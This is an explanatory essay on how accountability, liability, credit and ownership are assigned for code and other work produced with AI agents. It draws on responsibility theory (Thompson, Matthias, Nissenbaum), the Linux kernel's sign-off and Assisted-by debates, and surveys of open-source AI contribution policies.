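# Responsibility, liability and credit for software, papers and designs made by people and AI together

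## What has to be assigned when people specify and AI implements

Work that people make with artificial intelligence (AI) raises four questions: who must explain it, who gets credit for it, who, if anyone, owns it, and who, if anyone, must pay if it does harm. The same questions arise whenever people work together, but they have become harder to answer since about 2024, when the first coding agents appeared. These AI systems plan, write, run and revise code with little step-by-step direction, so a person can describe a program in ordinary language and deliver the result without having written a line. Other AI tools draft research papers, run analyses and draw designs in much the same way.

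Much software is already made this way. Developers on GitHub, a website that hosts code projects, submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before the project accepts them. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report, found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in one month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), though the count doesn't measure the quality of the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that engineers have to approve the code. A person therefore answers for what the AI wrote, and how well that arrangement holds up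 depends on who the person is, what they knew and exactly what they are answering for.

### The parties

An artifact is the finished program, paper, drawing or design file that somebody hands over. The specifier is the person who tells the AI system what to make and what counts as done. The AI then makes the artifact, but rarely from scratch. Programs in particular rely on components that other people wrote earlier and published for anyone to use. Those people usually don't know that the new artifact exists.

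A reviewer then checks the work and is often also the signer, who puts their name to the artifact and vouches for it. In some open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse), the signature refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text by which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The provider is the company that supplies the AI model or agent. A seller or publisher releases the artifact to the public, and a user relies on it, typically without knowing how it was made.

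One person can fill several of these roles. A student who asks an agent for a script, glances at it and runs it is the specifier, signer and user, so if the script deletes her thesis, there is little question about who is responsible. In a company, different people hold these roles, and some of them never meet.

Unlike the other parties, the AI system has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, even though it may have done nearly all the work. Any duties that arise from its share of the work must be assigned to a person or company, or nobody will have them.

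### Accountability, liability, credit and ownership

Accountability is a duty that one party owes another to explain the artifact, correct it and accept the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) borrows Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable actor owes an explanation to a "forum" that can question, judge and perhaps sanction the actor. The forum might be a government agency, a professional society or the people harmed. Anyone who calls an engineer accountable therefore has to say for what, to whom and under which circumstances. She may have to explain a bad change fully to her employer without ever speaking to the customer it harmed.

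Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. It often follows fault, but strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a company may owe money even if nobody in it did anything blameworthy. Cooper and colleagues point out that institutions sometimes hold a party accountable or liable because it can pay or can give explanations, even when it did not directly cause the harm. People often confuse liability with responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay neglects much that is useful in the idea of responsibility, especially answerability.

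Credit is recognition for having made something, including being named as an author of a paper or an inventor on a patent. Ownership is the right to control how others copy, use and sell the artifact, whether that right comes from copyright, a patent or a contract.

All four can fall to different parties, even in a small job. Suppose a junior architect describes a staircase to an AI design tool, a partner in the firm checks and seals the drawing, and a visitor later falls because the steps are uneven. The partner has to explain the drawing to the licensing board. The firm, or its insurer, may well have to pay the visitor. Under the contract, the client owns whatever rights exist in the plans. The junior architect got the credit when a magazine printed their name beside the staircase. None of this is improper, but the question "who is responsible for the staircase?" has no single answer until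 the person asking says which of the four they mean.

Separating ownership from liability is harder to defend. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among four barriers to accountability in computing. She was describing software companies that own their programs but disclaim responsibility for them in terms that customers click to accept. Her other barriers were the large number of people involved, the habit of treating "bugs" as nobody's fault, and the use of the computer as a scapegoat. A quarter of a century later, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the list and judged that accountability had still not been fully restored.

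### Disclosure as the record

Assigning any of the four requires knowing who or what did which part. A court that asks whether a reviewer took enough care will want to know what the reviewer was looking at. Anyone who claims to own a text may have to show which passages a human wrote. An AI-use disclosure provides some of this information. It is a statement, attached to an artifact, that its makers used AI, sometimes with a description of how.

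If nobody discloses that AI was used, it can be very hard to establish later. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. Some agents record changes under their own account. Others add a line to the message that accompanies each change, and many work under the developer's name and leave no mark on the change. In a snapshot from October 2025, the researchers found 850,157 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others were found through a line in the message that named the tool. In an earlier snapshot, 28,909 projects contained configuration files for Cursor, a rival product, but the same methods found no changes marked as Cursor's. Khosravani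 and Mockus treat their totals as a lower bound because the number of changes that carried no trace is unknown.

For much AI-written code, then, the public record is whatever lines developers and their tools happened to leave. Such a line does not show what the specifier asked for or whether anybody read the code, and it does not shift blame from one party to another.

### Many hands

Even a perfect record may show only that a dozen people each did a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. People usually respond by holding the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible for everything, or by blaming the group as a whole. Thompson thought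 both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he defended personal responsibility instead.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) holds a person morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The act or omission can be one cause among several. It is no excuse that someone else would have done the same, because every member of the organisation could say so in turn, and then no one would be responsible. Thompson also advises defining the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to identify the individual who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but possible to identify those who skipped the usual precautions when they drilled the well.

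Computing's standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators attributed the accidents to software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and a weak response to the first accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, but the investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because any one of the failings might not have been fatal without the others.

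### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes cases in which there seems to be no one to blame, whereas when many people contribute, there are too many candidates.

Andreas Matthias starts from the premise that people can be blamed only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. For ordinary machines, these conditions settle who is to blame quite well. If someone burns down the house while using a candle properly, only he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions for use, whether written or understood, mark the point where control passes from the manufacturer to the user.

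Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since delivery, and the building's owner did not order it. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody had enough control or knowledge to be justly blamed for the harm, which leaves society with a responsibility gap. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

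He also anticipated something close to the present situation. As programming methods advance, the programmer changes from a "coder", who writes each statement and can explain it, into a creator of "software organisms". The extreme case in 2004 was genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces the program, so a layer of machine-generated code separates programmers from their product.

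The argument fits coding agents badly in one respect. The elevator went on changing after delivery, while most code that an agent writes stays the same once it is finished, and a person can read and test it before anyone depends on it. Not knowing what it contains is therefore partly a choice. But Matthias also allowed that supervision may be impossible "for economic reasons", and this point does apply to coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that agents' contributions are larger than those of humans. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that, with agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. So reviewers were generally not approving code without checking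 it, but their time was scarce, which gives firms an obvious temptation to cut back on review.

### Answering for the choice to deploy

The main reply to Matthias is that although nobody chose the particular error, people had earlier chosen to use a kind of system that makes errors, decided how much checking to do and released the result to users. They controlled those choices, and others can fairly hold them answerable for the consequences.

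Thompson, writing about organisations rather than machines, argues that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure cannot plead ignorance if such mistakes were probable and the executive should have known it, as when everyone has strong incentives to finish fast. Matthias's own premises give this reply some support. He insists that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error, and whoever deploys such a system can know that too. He also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting elevators without a proper warning. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it looks like the main point for anyone deciding who should answer to the executive stranded by the elevator.

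The gap in responsibility is real and growing if blame requires a person to have foreseen the specific error. But if foreseeing the kind of error is enough, most of the gap closes, at least for code, since no competent programmer expects a long, unread change to be free of mistakes.

A company may still release a fault after testing with all reasonable care. Matthias's view of plain accidents would then apply, and society would blame nobody and spread the cost, for instance through insurance. "The people who chose to deploy it" also refers to more than one person, which brings back the problem of many hands. Thompson's remedy is to designate overseers in advance who have enough knowledge and independence to watch over the process and a duty to get it changed, so that if oversight fails, everyone knows who must answer for it. This works only if the overseers have real power over the process.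 Otherwise they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### The medicine-reminder app

In an invented case, a product manager at a company writes a specification for an app that reminds patients to take their medicine. A coding agent, supplied by another firm, writes the app. The agent handles dates and times with an open-source library that volunteers made and maintain. It submits its work as one large change. An engineer at the company approves the change four minutes later, and the company sells the app.

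One of the buyers lives in Paris and takes a tablet every evening. On a trip to New York, she takes it at 8 p.m. on Monday and taps the screen to confirm. The app's log still uses Paris time, where it is 2 a.m. on Tuesday, so it records the tablet under Tuesday. But the app uses the phone's New York time to decide which day to check, so it looks for a Monday entry, finds none and reminds her again. She assumes she forgot and takes a second dose.

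Who can explain to her what happened? The engineer approved code that she can hardly have read. The product manager knows what she asked for but may know nothing about how the app stores dates. Responsibility also depends on where the mistake was. Perhaps the specification should have covered travel, or the agent called the library incorrectly, or the library itself returned the wrong day, in which case volunteers who had never heard of the app wrote the faulty line. It is also unclear whether the four minutes were the engineer's failure or that of a company that gave her more code than anyone could read.

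If the patient falls ill, she could seek compensation from the company, the agent's provider or the engineer personally, and it is unclear whether she would have to prove that any of them was careless. She might also ask whether anyone should have told her that an agent wrote the app. Even if she is unharmed, a competitor might copy the code, and the company would then have to show that it owns code no employee wrote. If the app had worked and won a design prize, someone would have had to decide whom to credit.

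## How a signature makes one person answer for AI-written code

The engineer who approved the medicine app after four minutes did not record what she was vouching for. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and most web servers, have had to do so since 2004. Anyone who contributes a change adds a line with their name that refers to a statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). In early 2026 the kernel's developers extended this rule to AI-written code, mainly by requiring that a human still add the line.

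### What the signer certifies

The DCO was a response to a lawsuit. In 2003 the SCO Group, which claimed rights in the older Unix operating system, sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. Linux's developers had no systematic record of who had contributed what, or by what right. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, proposed the certificate in 2004.

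A contributor who signs certifies at least one of three things. Under clause (a), the contributor created the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence. Under clause (b), the change is based on earlier work and, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, a suitable open-source licence covers that work and allows them to submit it with modifications. Under clause (c), the contributor received the change from someone who had already certified it, and the contributor has not altered it. Under clause (d), which applies in every case, the contributor accepts that the change and the sign-off are public and that the project may keep the record indefinitely.

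The certificate is about rights to the code, not its quality, so a developer can honestly sign a change that doesn't work.

The signature is a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the message that accompanies a change. It consists of the words "Signed-off-by", a name and an email address. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, will add this automatically if the developer asks, so the line does not prove that a person typed it or read the message above it. The name gives the signature its force, because the kernel does not accept anonymous contributions and whoever finds a problem later knows whom to ask.

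A contributor emails a change to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of that part of the kernel, under a subject line that begins with "[PATCH]". Other developers criticise it, and the contributor sends revised versions. A satisfied reviewer can offer a "Reviewed-by" line, which expresses a belief that the change is sound but expressly gives no warranty. The maintainer then applies the change and adds a second sign-off below the contributor's, usually relying on clause (c), before asking Torvalds to merge a batch of such changes. The sign-offs, read from top to bottom, show the route the code took. For example, Levin (2025), in *[PATCH] docs*, signed the commit that introduced the kernel's AI rules first, as contributor, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed second.

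An invented message shows how a small AI-assisted fix might have looked in early October 2026:

```
usb: serial: free the buffer when probe fails

If the second allocation fails, the driver returns without
freeing the first buffer. Free it before returning.

Fixes: 3f9c1a7be204 ("usb: serial: add Acme adapter support")
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Tom Okafor <tom@example.org>
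Signed-off-by: Mei Lindqvist <mei@example.org>
```

Ruiz told an agent what to fix and submitted the result. Okafor reviewed it and Lindqvist, the maintainer, accepted it. The "Fixes" line identifies the earlier change that introduced the bug. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind coding agents. That line has since disappeared from the kernel's rules.

### The kernel's rules for AI

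The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add Signed-off-by lines because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

The last of these duties goes well beyond the DCO. A contributor who signs for AI-written code answers for its faults as well as its origin, and cannot blame the agent when a maintainer complains. In the terms that Cooper and colleagues borrowed from Bovens, the mailing list is the forum. People on it can question the signer in public, and maintainers can refuse the signer's next patch, but they cannot make anyone pay compensation.

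The rules do not define "reviewing", though, and nobody has to show that they did it. A person who signs after four minutes makes the same promise as one who spent a week on the code. The signature therefore identifies who must answer for the code but does not ensure that they are able to do so.

In the second half of 2026 the developers added a procedure for bugs that AI finds, which addresses part of this weakness by requiring evidence. The assistant must first read all the process documentation, not just passages found by keyword search. For any nontrivial bug, it must try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, because the developers think an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. Next it must compile and test the fix, discard any fix that fails, describe the working one in a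 commit without signing it, and identify the right maintainers. It must say what it couldn't test. The stated reason for the procedure is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

Last, the assistant must judge from the kernel's threat model whether the bug is a security vulnerability, and leave the result to the human reporter. It "must never send anything itself". An agent could easily email the patch to the maintainer, so the rule is meant to make a person decide whether to send it. That person may still forward the patch unread, but they will have sent it under their own name, and the maintainer can use the reproducer to check the main claim without trusting them.

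AI now reviews Linux kernel patches as well as writing them. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a plan, announced in August, to run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings. A model may therefore write a patch and other models criticise it before a maintainer looks at it. Humans still sign off on the patches, and their sign-offs cover a growing amount of work that no human did.

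### The Assisted-by line

The kernel's developers also wanted to know when a contributor had used AI, and they changed their position on this within a year. A draft from November 2025 proposed an Assisted-by trailer and listed bad examples, including a plain "AI", which was too vague, and a sign-off in the name of an "AI Assistant", which was never acceptable. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, asked to leave the trailer out until people had discussed it in person, which they did at that year's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 invited developers. Afterwards Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, proposed a version that named both the tool and the model, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". Corbet asked for a separate file, waited for objections and reported on 6 January 2026 that "nobody screamed". Torvalds merged the policy in February, for Linux 7.0.

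In March the developers added text warning everyone who submits patches that leaving the trailer out "may impede the acceptance of your work", and Levin proposed that the script that checks patches for formal errors should recognise the trailer.

By July some maintainers wanted to loosen the requirement. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information. He proposed the bare form "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still mark a patch for careful review. The next day Layton (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, proposed dropping the requirement altogether, since not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected to dropping it. He didn't care about the model's name, but he wanted to know when someone had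 used an LLM, and he already found that useful for many patches in his areas. Theodore Ts'o pointed out a practical reason to leave the name out, since some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

Three weeks later, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated Brauner's change. He was nervous about doing so because he did not think it was his role to set such policy. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by lines out of patches before applying them. A contributor could therefore have disclosed everything properly without the disclosure appearing in the kernel's history. Corbet asked whether the shorter form would be enough to end the practice. The developers adopted the shorter form.

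The change made it harder to find patches made with a particular model. Models differ in their typical mistakes, and providers replace them every few months. If developers learned in 2027 that one model regularly mishandled a certain kind of lock, they could search for its name to find the patches to re-examine, but a search for "LLM" would return every labelled patch from every model. Reviewers lose less, because they mostly need to know what the contributor used the model for. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, suggested recording that, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and had already got an agent to add such notes. The bare form didn't include them. It also left unclear how much help was enough to require the line. One participant in the July discussion pointed out that it could cover both a patch generated from a single prompt and one that a developer had checked carefully.

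The bare form lasted only a few months before the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed on 8 October 2026 to drop the trailer. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on the Linux news site LWN, only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to that point carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use LLMs. The first figure counts patches and the second counts people, but nobody at the meeting seems to have thought the labelling was close to complete. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Corbet told the room to enforce the requirement or drop it. Enforcement had little chance because a contributor can deny using AI and there is no definite proof, as a developer had written in the earlier discussion of Brauner's draft. Thomas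 Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" line instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find one useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

Levin posted the removal the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that even Kroah-Hartman now supported it. Laurent Pinchart argued that a rule can set expectations even if some people break it. Torvalds replied by sarcastically proposing to forbid compilers too, and said that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use.

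As of December 2026, the published Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants has no section on attribution and does not mention Assisted-by. The ban on AI sign-offs and the four human duties are unchanged. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and people at the Summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. This suits reviewers, who get a sentence or two instead of a label. It is less useful to someone investigating a fault years later, because the cover letter is stored in the mailing list archive, not in the message attached to each change.

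In the blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), LPAR complains that if terrible defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused them. A month before the Summit, Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, had said that the trailer was the proper way to check Torvalds's joke that AI had made a test release larger. But so many patches were unlabelled that searching the trailers for either purpose would have missed much of the AI-written code, and a low count would have been misleading. The record that the kernel project abandoned was poor, but it was the only one that covered the whole project.

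### Recording which lines an agent wrote

A trailer describes a whole change, even if the agent wrote two lines of it and the developer wrote two hundred. Git can show who last changed each line of a file, but it names the commit's author even when an agent wrote the line. Some newer tools try to record which lines came from an agent. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, has the coding agent report each edit as it works. When the developer commits the change, the extension stores a list of the agent's lines, with the tool and model, in a note attached to the commit. It also tries to keep the list correct when developers later reorganise the history. Agent Trace, which the company behind Cursor published in January 2026, is a common format that lets different agents label ranges of lines as human, AI or mixed and link them to the conversation that produced them.

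Such records would have met several of the objections in the kernel's debate. They require no effort from the contributor, don't depend on anyone admitting to using AI, and can show what the model did. But they work only if the agent reports its edits. Code that a developer copies from a chat window into a file looks like the developer's own, and anyone who wants to hide an agent's work can leave the recording tool switched off. The records also don't answer the question that the DCO was written to answer. Agent Trace expressly leaves out legal ownership and the training data behind a model's output, so even a perfect record would show that a model wrote a line, but not whether the line was new or reproduced from the training data.

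### Can anyone certify what a model wrote?

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, usually without the original licence notice. Suppose Ruiz asks an agent for a new driver, and the code it returns includes sixty lines from a company's published but restrictively licensed code. The lines compile and pass her tests. She reads every line, as the kernel's rules require, but cannot tell that they belong to someone else.

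None of the DCO's clauses fits her case well. Clause (a) requires that she created the driver at least in part, and whether giving instructions is enough is partly a question of copyright law. It also requires that she has the right to submit the code, which she cannot establish by reading it. Clause (b) would require her to vouch for the licence of the earlier work, but she doesn't know which work that was, or whether there was any. Clause (c) requires that another person certified the code before her, and the kernel project holds that an agent cannot do so.

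The QEMU project, which develops an open-source program that imitates a complete computer in software, adopted a strict policy in June 2025. It declined any contribution that its maintainers knew or suspected to contain AI-generated content. The project reasoned that signers must understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, that this status is unsettled for AI output, and that it was unclear how anyone could comply with clauses (b) or (c). Training a model only on open-source code would not solve the problem, because some open-source licences are incompatible with each other. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output went into the patch. The project expected the policy to evolve and allowed case-by-case exceptions, but the contributor had to show that the licence status of the tool's output was clear, which few users of a commercial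 model could do.

In 2024, NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, restricted LLM-generated code without banning it outright. Its commit guidelines presume that such code is "tainted code", which nobody may add without written approval from the project's core developers. The rule was still in force in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). This moves the decision from the individual contributor to a small group that can be held responsible for it. The group knows no more than the contributor about what the model memorised, but it can reject a large new file and approve a trivial fix.

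All code contributed to the Linux kernel must be compatible with the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License. The signer is responsible for making sure that it is, but the rules do not explain how to check.

There is a decent case for the kernel's answer. The DCO has always depended on good faith. Human programmers remember code too, including code from former employers, and nobody asked them to prove that a patch contained none of it. Many kernel patches are also short repairs, like Ruiz's buffer fix, and the surrounding code largely determines their form, which leaves little room for a memorised passage. But the comparison with human memory is weaker than it looks, because a programmer who once worked on proprietary Unix code knows that she did and can stay away from the matching parts of Linux. The user of a model doesn't know what went into it, so her signature on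 its output certifies only that she has no reason to suspect copying. That is probably enough for a three-line fix, but it is weak assurance for a new driver of several thousand lines, where QEMU's reading of the certificate seems more faithful.

QEMU and NetBSD are no better than the kernel at detecting AI-written code, so their rules also depend on contributors' honesty. Ignoring them clearly breaks a rule, whereas a kernel contributor may follow all the documentation and still sign a passage that a model memorised. If a rights holder later finds such a passage in a kernel driver, the maintainers can remove it and ask the signer which model produced it, but they would have to ask every other contributor to find the rest of that model's code.

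## What open-source projects require of AI-assisted contributions

The kernel's rules apply only to contributions to the kernel, so a developer who also sends fixes to a search engine and a charting library has to follow those projects' rules too. Such a set of rules, called an AI contribution policy, tells contributors whether they may use AI, on what conditions, and what they must disclose. Most of these policies are very new. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files that popular projects devote entirely to their AI contribution policies, of which 8 were created in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

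### What the policies contain

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for policies on AI-assisted contributions. They looked for dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines that mention AI, and instruction files for coding agents that contain the word "policy". They found policies in 245 projects and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation. They classified all 281 policies, which they quote as they stood in August 2026. Two of them independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed 90% of the time.

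Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. About two thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Nearly half (48.8%) require disclosure, and 43.4% state that the human contributor is accountable for the contribution. The rest don't mention accountability, perhaps because their maintainers have always held people responsible for what they submit.

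These are shares of policies, and most projects don't seem to have a policy. The search found none in about seven out of eight of the 2,000 projects, though it will have missed some rules kept on separate websites.

It is also hard to tell whether projects are becoming more welcoming to AI-assisted work. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier survey of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed it. But the later survey also covered less popular projects and instruction files for agents, which are most likely to exist where maintainers use agents themselves. These differences alone may explain the rise to 83.3%. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives a more recent count from a website that tracks large projects. On 20 November 2026, the site listed 221 projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions.

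Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of the policies they read forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and only 13.9% permit them. The developers of Vector, a tool for collecting data from computer systems, encourage contributors to use AI but tell them to "keep conversations human". The distinction makes some sense, because a contributor's answers to a reviewer's questions are often the best evidence that the contributor understands the code.

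Policies that specify where to disclose AI use mostly name the pull request description (68 of 105 mentions) or the commit message (28). Pull request descriptions, like the kernel's cover letters, suit reviewers but don't stay attached to the code. Policies vary more in what they require contributors to disclose. Of the 122 requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 56 are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool, 16 for the extent of its use and 9 for the model version.

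The rules also change quickly. Maintainers had revised 51% of the 92 dedicated files at least once. When they gave a reason, it was most often to tighten quality controls. Under one file, contributors must now prove that AI-assisted changes work. The developers of Meilisearch, a search engine, required disclosure of AI use in August 2026. By 11 November, they were refusing all AI-generated content from outside contributors, according to the tracker Open Source Says No.

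### Ban it, set conditions or ignore the tool

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the reasoning behind such rules by reading the policies of 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026, along with the discussions that led to them. They sorted the projects by how the maintainers understood the problem. Fourteen (20.9%) prohibited AI-generated work, 40 (59.7%) admitted it under special conditions, and 13 (19.4%) applied their ordinary quality rules whatever tool the contributor had used. Twenty-three projects mixed elements of more than one category. The sample includes only projects with explicit rules on AI, so these percentages do not describe open source in general.

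The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and prose, paraphrases of either, AI translation and even AI spelling correction. QEMU and NetBSD restrict AI code because of doubts about its origin, but the best argument for Zig's ban concerns the people who contribute. Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, points out in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that a maintainer could often make a change faster than they can help a newcomer finish it. Zig's maintainers help anyway, treating each first pull request as a bet on the person who sent it, because a newcomer who stays may become a trusted expert whose work is worth many times the effort of helping them.

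Zig receives more pull requests than its maintainers can review, so they have to choose which contributors to spend time on. Cro considers people who rely on LLMs a bad choice. Some sent code that didn't compile, and others submitted a 10,000-line change as their first pull request. A few said they had used no AI, then answered reviewers' questions with text that was plainly a model's mistaken output. Cro grants that an LLM user could be a valuable contributor, but sees no reason to take the risk while so many other people are waiting.

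This argument depends on having a queue of contributors to choose from, which a project with two tired maintainers and no volunteers lacks. It also doesn't really explain the ban on using AI to correct spelling, since spelling reveals little about whether someone understands a compiler. But it holds whether or not AI-written code can be detected, and however copyright law develops.

A ban on AI-assisted contributions may lead a project to turn away good work. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, keep their own version of the Zig programming language and changed it so that Bun compiled four times as fast. Willison (2026) noted that, because of Zig's ban, they had no plans to offer the change to Zig. But one of Zig's core contributors explained that they would have refused that patch even without the ban, for reasons of language design.

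llama.cpp is a program for running language models on ordinary computers. In spring 2026 the project accepted AI-assisted pull requests only if a person had written most of the code and the contributor disclosed any use of AI.

The case for conditions is that they let useful work in and move the burden of checking it back to the contributor. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the security tool Kyverno, traces that project's policy to a message from a maintainer who had just received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. Under the policy, contributors must take responsibility for what they submit, including whatever their prompts produced. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, declined to ban LLMs because agents can write good code. Its maintainers still want to know about LLM use in advance, because LLMs are good at producing text that looks like a contributor's hard work, and reviewers then feel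 obliged to give detailed feedback that the contributor has not earned.

Conditions on AI use are harder to apply than a ban or no special rule. A maintainer reading a patch for llama.cpp cannot tell whether a person wrote 60% of it or 40%. Honest contributors have more to fill in and, as Yang and colleagues point out, may worry that reviewers will treat work labelled as AI-assisted differently.

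The curl project, which makes a program for transferring data over networks, applies the same licensing and quality rules whether or not a contributor used AI. This has the great advantage of not relying on anyone's honesty. It also takes little of the maintainers' time because, according to Chiang, no human reviews a pull request until it has passed about 200 automatic test jobs. The same approach takes much more time in a project without such tests. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a contribution is good, however, and Cro complains about contributors who submit a random solution that happens to pass.

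Curl does take some account of AI use in security reports, which are urgent and slow to check. No test suite can confirm that a reported vulnerability is real. The project had paid for confirmed reports since 2019. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were genuine, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were, and curl's author blamed a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026. It also advises people not to paste in AI-written reports and bans anyone who sends an invented one.

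### Conflicting rules and degrees of disclosure

A contributor who wants to be open about using AI can still break the rules. Hora and colleagues, and Hora and Robbes before them, collected the following instructions:

| Project | What a contributor who used AI should do |
|---|---|
| Kafka (data streaming) | Add a Co-Authored-By, Generated-by or similar trailer to the commit |
| RustPython (a version of Python) | Name the tool and the extent of its use, with an Assisted-by trailer and no Co-authored-by |
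| Nextcloud (file storage) | Declare it in the pull request and add an Assisted-by trailer to each commit |
| Requests (a library for web requests) | Remove any AI co-author tag and take ownership of every line |
| ClickHouse (a database) | Nothing; disclosure is optional |

Some agents add a Co-authored-by line by default. A developer who leaves it in place satisfies Kafka's maintainers but breaks the rules of RustPython and Requests.

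The reasoning behind the rule at Requests is sensible. Naming an agent as a co-author suggests that it shares the responsibility, and an agent cannot take any. *AI Contribution Policies*, ai-policy.dev's collection of ready-made texts, includes one that goes further and forbids AI disclosure notes altogether, on the principle that a contributor's tools are their own business. But removing the tag also removes the evidence that studies like Khosravani and Mockus's rely on.

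Other projects want more detail than a trailer provides. For PicoClaw, an AI assistant whose developers built much of it with AI, every pull request must state one of three levels:

- **Fully AI-generated:** the AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** the AI produced a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and the AI offered suggestions or nothing at all.

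PicoClaw's last level covers both patches written with an AI's advice and patches no AI touched, so its label cannot identify purely human work. Kornia, a computer vision library, has a separate category for purely human work. Its other two categories are "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Kornia acknowledges in its policy that the line between these two is fuzzy and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. That promise probably makes contributors more likely to answer honestly.

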